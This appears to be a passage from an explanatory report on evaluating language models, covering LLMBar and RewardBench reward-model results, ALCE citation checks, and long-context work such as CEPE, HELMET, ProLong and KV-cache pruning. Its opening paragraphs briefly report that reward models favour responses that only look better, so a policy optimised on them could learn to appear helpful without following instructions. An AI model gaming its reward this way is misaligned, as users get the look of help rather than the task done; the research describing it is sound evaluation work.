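LLMBar can also test *reward models*, which learn from people's or AI systems' preferences to score responses. Developers often use these scores to train other models. On the adversarial pairs, an AlpacaFarm reward model trained on language models' preferences was right 31.1% of the time, and one trained on people's preferences was right 38.0% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so both usually gave the higher score to the response that only looked better. On the natural pairs, they were right 68% and 70% of the time. A language model trained to maximize these reward models' scores could learn to sound helpful without doing what the user asked.

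### RewardBench and newer tests

LLMBar became much more widely used through *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI. *RewardBench* tested more than 80 reward models and included all 419 LLMBar pairs in its Chat Hard section, where they make up 92% of the material. The pairs exposed weaknesses that other tests missed. Starling-RM-34B had the fifth-best overall score among open models, but it was right on only 31.3% of the Neighbor pairs, compared with 91.0% of the natural pairs. ArmoRM, the overall leader, scored between 66.0% and 77.2% on the four adversarial types, far above AlpacaFarm's reward models.

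Small evaluators still make many errors on the adversarial pairs. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) trained evaluators with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on these pairs. Their method raised the larger evaluator's score from 57.1% to 70.2%, still below GPT-4's 2023 score with a plain prompt. The smaller evaluator reached 65.0%.

For larger models, researchers have moved on to harder tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts from people, and models scored about 20 points lower on it on average than on the original RewardBench. An evaluator usually has to pick the best of four responses, so chance is about 25%. In published results collected by Xu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% overall and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%, but they scored only 61.9% and 41.9% on judging whether a response follows precise instructions.

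By March 2026, Wen and colleagues considered both LLMBar and RewardBench 2 close to saturation, meaning the best evaluators scored too high for the tests to separate them well. Their own benchmark includes longer conversations and standing instructions from developers, while LLMBar has only single exchanges. Judges must also rank several responses instead of just picking the best one. They score 1 for the correct order and about 0 for an order unrelated to it. With a checklist of each instruction's requirements, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 and people scored 0.755. Reward models worked without the checklist, and none scored above 0.2. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513 under the same conditions, so the missing checklist alone doesn't explain the reward models' low scores.

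### Gao on checking model output

The ALCE paper explains why Gao stressed citations in his 2025 talk. Gao and his colleagues argue that users find it harder to trust or check an answer given without evidence. They chose 100-word passages because people can check these more easily than the whole web pages that Bing Chat cited. They wanted to avoid irrelevant citations but didn't penalize every redundant one, because a reader may want several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

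They also hoped that citing sources would make answers more accurate, but their results were mixed. On ELI5, ChatGPT's answers covered 18.6% of the expected claims when it wrote from memory and 12.0% when it had five passages to read, partly because some passages were irrelevant. But when a program added citations to the answers written from memory, the citations fully supported only 15.5% of the statements, so readers would have had trouble checking the answers.

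In the LLMBar paper, Zeng and colleagues warn that if researchers' evaluators can't distinguish real instruction following from superficial quality, the field may promote models that are good at imitating capable assistants instead of models that carry out the task.

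## Building and testing models that read long texts

A model that answers questions from web pages can use only the pages that fit in its context window. In his lecture slides *Long-Context Language Models*, Gao estimates that 100 web pages come to about 100,000 tokens. In early 2024, he and Howard Yen set out to extend Meta's Llama-2, which could handle 4,096 tokens. Their first attempt, CEPE, was fast but unreliable. Its failures led to a benchmark, HELMET, which guided the training of a second model, ProLong.

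### Why long inputs are costly

Nearly all language models rely on *attention*. To process a token, the model compares it with every earlier token and uses the results to determine how much information to take from each. A text of 8,000 tokens requires about 32 million comparisons in each layer of the network, and one of 16,000 requires about 128 million, so doubling the length roughly quadruples this part of the work.

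Memory use is still a problem, even though it only doubles when the length doubles. For every token, each layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them each time it writes a new token. *Cache Me If You Can* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of this store, the *KV cache*, at 42 gigabytes for a 128K-token prompt to Llama-3-70B. (In these papers K means 1,024, so 128K is 131,072 tokens.) The cache would take up over half the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU, before counting the model itself.

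The model also needs information about word order. The usual method rotates each token's vectors by angles that depend on its position. Training on 4,096 positions doesn't cover the rotations for position 8,000, and the model's predictions become much worse there. Training on longer texts would help, but long documents are scarce. According to Gao's slides, a Wikipedia article averages about 500 tokens and a book 147,000.

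### CEPE: reading in parallel chunks

Yen, Gao and Chen (2024), in *Long-Context Language Modeling with Parallel Context Encoding*, extended the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 without changing any of its parameters. CEPE, short for Context Expansion with Parallel Encoding, works as follows:

1. Reserve the end of the input, usually 4,096 tokens, for Llama-2 itself. Cut everything before it into chunks of 256 tokens.
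2. Run each chunk separately through a small second network, the encoder, which produces one vector per token.
3. Join the vectors from all the chunks into one list.
4. In every layer of Llama-2, use an added attention module to draw information from that list.

CEPE saves computation by never comparing tokens in different chunks with each other. For a 128K-token input, it needs roughly 560 million comparisons per layer, while full attention needs 8.6 billion. It also uses 1/256 of the memory for each encoded token, because it stores one small vector instead of a key and a value in every layer. Yen and colleagues trained only the encoder and the added modules, which total 1.8 billion parameters, on sequences of 8,192 tokens.

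They judged the result mainly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts real text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity is 2.8, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect. On scientific papers, Llama-2 had a perplexity of 2.6 with 4,096 tokens and over 1,000 with 8,192, while CEPE had a perplexity of 2.5 with 8,192.

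With 128K tokens, CEPE was 9.9 times as fast as YaRN-128K, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned for long inputs, and used 38.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 235.6. Its perplexity was lower on scientific papers (2.22 compared with 2.36) and about the same on one collection of books, but Yen and colleagues had only ten documents per data set at that length. At 32K, where they had 5,000 sequences for each, CEPE was slightly worse than a similar YaRN model on all five data sets.

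CEPE showed larger weaknesses in other tests. In one, the model had to classify questions by type after seeing labeled examples. Llama-2 was right 48.0% of the time with two examples and 87.7% with 40. When 38 of the 40 went through CEPE's encoder, accuracy was 47.5%, so the extra examples did not help. Yen and colleagues suspect that the model needs to compare the examples with each other, which it can't do when they are encoded in separate chunks. CEPE did better on some similar tasks, but was always less accurate than Llama-2 with all 40 examples.

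CEPE also struggled with the planted-sentence test, usually called "needle in a haystack". The tester hides a sentence, such as a tip about what to do in San Francisco, in a long text made of unrelated essays and asks the model about it. CEPE answered perfectly at around 10,000 tokens and at some lengths near 14,000, but did worse at other lengths.

A model can have good perplexity and still fail in ways like these because nearby text is enough to predict most words. StreamingLLM, another method in the comparison, keeps only the first four tokens and about 2,000 recent ones. On 128K-token books, its perplexity was 5.06, better than YaRN-128K's 5.27, although it had discarded almost the whole book.

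### HELMET: a broader test

Gao (2024), in the abstract for a talk that December, explains that CEPE's trouble with basic synthetic tasks motivated the work on a better benchmark. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, tested 59 models with inputs of 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens. The benchmark has seven categories:

| Category | Task |
|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | Find a value in a long list of random keys and values, or a planted number among similar decoys |
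| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | Answer a question from a large set of Wikipedia passages, only one or two of which contain the answer |
| Re-ranking | Put the ten passages most relevant to a query in order |
| Citations | Answer a question and cite the supporting passages, using data from ALCE |
| Learning from examples | Classify sentences after seeing many labeled examples, with numbers in place of meaningful labels |
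| Long-document questions | Answer questions about a novel or film script |
| Summarization | Summarize a novel or a set of legal documents |

The wrong passages in the RAG tasks are search results for the same question, so they are much more distracting than unrelated essays. The team also put the right passage at different positions, in case a model overlooked some parts of the input.

Earlier benchmarks often scored summaries by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference written by a person. Yen and colleagues instead had GPT-4o check which of the reference's claims appeared in the summary and whether the reference supported each sentence of the summary. For 128K-token novels, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B had similar ROUGE scores, 17.0 and 17.3, but they scored 32.9 and 15.3 under the new measure. GPT-4o was grading its own summaries, which might favor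 it, but its judgments of whether the reference supported a summary's sentences agreed closely with people's.

#### The planted sentence as a weak test

The ProLong project showed that the planted-sentence test can miss large differences between models. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B with a recipe that an earlier group had developed using only perplexity and planted sentences. The resulting model and Llama-3.1-70B both scored 100 on planted sentences, but on re-ranking it scored 23.1 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 49.2. Re-ranking is harder because a model has to judge and compare many plausible passages, rather than just find text that doesn't belong.

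The planted-sentence test can also underrate a model. In the HELMET experiments with 128K-token inputs, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 36.2 on this test but 59.7 on re-ranking, the highest re-ranking score of any model tested.

Across 35 models, the rank correlation between planted-sentence scores and scores on each realistic category was never above 0.8. Most models scored close to 100 or close to zero on the planted-sentence test, so it can't separate good models from each other. RAG scores predicted scores in the other categories better, and Yen and colleagues recommend using RAG tasks for quick checks during development.

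However, no single category predicts performance in all the others. Scores on citing passages and learning from examples correlated only weakly with scores in other categories. Closed models such as GPT-4o led by 30 to 40 points on citations and re-ranking at 128K tokens, but several open models beat them at learning from examples.

### ProLong: a training recipe

Gao and Alexander Wettig, the equal first authors, used part of HELMET to choose a recipe for turning Llama-3-8B, which has an 8K-token window, into a long-context model. They tried most choices in short training runs of 5 billion tokens and fine-tuned each model on instructions before testing it, because fine-tuning could reverse a result. For example, models trained on a high proportion of long documents had the best recall before fine-tuning but did much worse afterward.

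#### Choosing the data

The team first compared sources of long documents. Code files are usually short, so the team joined all the files in a software project into one document.

| Long documents | Recall | Learning from examples | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 84.1 | 67.5 | 50.9 |
| Scientific papers | 90.3 | 68.0 | 51.4 |
| Code repositories | 99.2 | 61.2 | 52.3 |
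| Books | 94.9 | 72.2 | 53.8 |
| Half books, half code | 96.0 | 73.9 | 54.6 |

In these runs, the researchers used 60% long data and 40% short, the best ratio they found. Choosing the ratio by perplexity on books would have led to a worse mix, because perplexity kept improving as the share of long data rose to 100%, while task scores got worse.

The model averaged 54.6 on long tasks when its short data came from the team's mixture of web text, Wikipedia, mathematics, scientific papers and other sources, compared with 52.0 to 53.0 when it came from three existing collections. The team's mixture also best preserved performance on short tests, where the average fell only from 66.0 to 65.5.

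#### Training length and fine-tuning

The final model started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues trained it on 20 billion tokens in sequences of up to 64K tokens, then on another 20 billion in sequences of up to 512K. The training data was 30% code, 30% books, 3% textbooks and 37% short texts. They also slowed the rotations that encode position, so that distant positions would look more like those in its earlier training.

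Training at 512K tokens improved results even on 64K inputs. Starting from the same model, training on 4 billion more tokens gave a re-ranking score of 28.0 at 64K and 32.9 at 512K. Recall was also higher with 512K training, at 98.5 compared with 95.0, while the other two categories in this comparison barely changed. One possible reason is that longer documents provide far more practice at connecting distant text. A 64K document contains one pair of tokens that are a full 64K apart, counting both ends. Eight such documents contain eight pairs, while a single 512K document of the same total length contains 458,753. This difference matters less if a model can apply what it learns at one distance to another, which it probably can to some extent.

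The longer sequences were expensive. The second 20 billion tokens took 12,200 GPU-hours, compared with 2,200 for the first.

For the final fine-tuning, the team used only UltraChat, a collection of conversations averaging 1,200 tokens. Other developers had added long questions and answers written by a language model. When the team made such data 1% of the total, the model's average score fell from 55.7 to 54.1, and at 50% it fell to 43.3. The small drop at 1% could be chance, since 10% did slightly better than 3%, but no mixture beat short conversations alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data may have helped other teams by making up for too little earlier training on long documents.

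#### Results and limits

The next table gives HELMET scores with 128K tokens.

| Category | ProLong (8B) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 98.8 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 99.9 |
| RAG | 63.2 | 59.5 | 56.2 | 70.2 |
| Learning from examples | 86.5 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 86.3 |
| Re-ranking | 22.5 | 14.0 | 24.5 | 50.0 |
| Long-document questions | 43.9 | 43.2 | 56.3 | 59.3 |
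| Summarization | 29.2 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 43.2 |
| Citations | 1.4 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 44.3 |
| Average | 49.4 | 46.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 |

ProLong beat Llama-3.1-8B in every category except citations, where both scored close to zero. (Gao and colleagues write that the exception was summarization, but their own scores show it was citations.) ProLong used 40 billion tokens for long-context training, about 5% of the roughly 800 billion Meta used for that stage of Llama-3.1. The reduction in computation was probably smaller, because each token takes more computation to process in a 512K sequence.

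ProLong's advantage over Llama-3.1-8B is also limited to the longest inputs. In the HELMET paper's results, Llama-3.1-8B averaged one to two points higher at 8K, 32K and 64K.

The evidence for the full 512K window is mixed. ProLong's question-answering score rose from 46.7 to 49.7 when it could read 512K tokens of a document instead of 128K. In NoCha, a test from another group, a model must correctly judge both a true and a false claim about a recent novel. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. ProLong scored 28.4% on books under 75K tokens but 20.3% on those over 180K.

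All the training experiments started from Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters, so the 60:40 ratio and the advice on fine-tuning might not hold for larger models or other families. The team also chose the recipe using some of the HELMET tasks that appear in the final scores, so the headline average may slightly overstate ProLong's ability, although they didn't train on those tasks and ProLong also did well on tasks they had held back.

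### Long outputs and smaller caches

HELMET has long inputs but mostly short answers. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests 23 models on tasks that need outputs of about 500, 2K or 8K tokens. Gao is the sixth of its eight authors. The six tasks include turning a web page into a table, tracing a route through a list of connected cities and planning a trip by working through the options in a set order. Each task has a fixed procedure, so a program rather than a language model can check the result.

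GPT-4o's average score fell from 94.8 on the shortest outputs to 38.1 on the longest. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest on the longest outputs, at 54.0. Models made more mistakes later in their answers, even when the researchers supplied a correct version of everything up to that point.

ProLong scored 20.1, 9.0 and 4.4 at the three lengths, below Llama-3.1-8B's 29.7, 20.7 and 5.3. Its short fine-tuning may partly explain the gap, since Meta tuned Llama-3.1 on far more instruction data. The finding that short instructions are enough is about reading long texts and may not extend to writing them.

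The *Cache Me If You Can* paper, on which Gao is third author after Adithya Bhaskar and Wettig, returns to the memory problem. Many methods delete less useful entries from the KV cache, but their developers measured the savings differently. Some methods delete nothing until the model has read the whole prompt, so peak memory stays high. Bhaskar and colleagues propose adding up the entries in memory at every step and expressing the sum as a share of the total for full attention, which they call the *KV footprint*. With eight tokens, full attention holds 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 entries, so a method that holds 26 has a footprint of 72%. They compare methods by the smallest footprint that keeps at least 90% of the model's original score.

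Their own method, PruLong, learns which attention heads (the parallel units within each layer) need the whole text. The other heads keep only the start of the text and the most recent part. On recall tasks, PruLong needed a footprint of 46%, compared with 58% for DuoAttention, the method it builds on. The researchers trained PruLong on ProLong's books and code. When they used a planted-information task instead, its recall score in one setting fell from 91.4 to 65.2, so planted text worked poorly for training as well as for testing.

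No method was best on every task. An improved version of PyramidKV, an older method, needed a memory footprint of less than 34% for RAG but 64% for recall, and no method saved much memory on travel planning. All the main comparisons used Llama-3.1-8B. A smaller footprint also doesn't always make a system faster.

Researchers are still working on this problem, and they still test models with planted sentences. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses them alongside broader tests. Its experiments also cover newer models that need less memory because only a minority of their layers keep a growing cache.

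### Context windows in 2026

The leading models of late 2026 accept about eight times as much text as HELMET's longest inputs. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, according to a cloud provider's catalog that EconoTimes (2026) cites. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's model, with up to 922,000 for the input and up to 128,000 for the answer. The price per input token doubles above 272,000 tokens. These windows are about twice the size of ProLong's, though Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a window of two million tokens in 2024.

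Neither listing includes a long-context score, and the HELMET results above are for much older models, so they don't show how well the 2026 models use their context windows. Window size alone is a poor guide to performance. The instruction-tuned models in HELMET's main comparison all had claimed windows of at least 128K tokens, but their average scores at that length ranged from 24.2 to 64.8.
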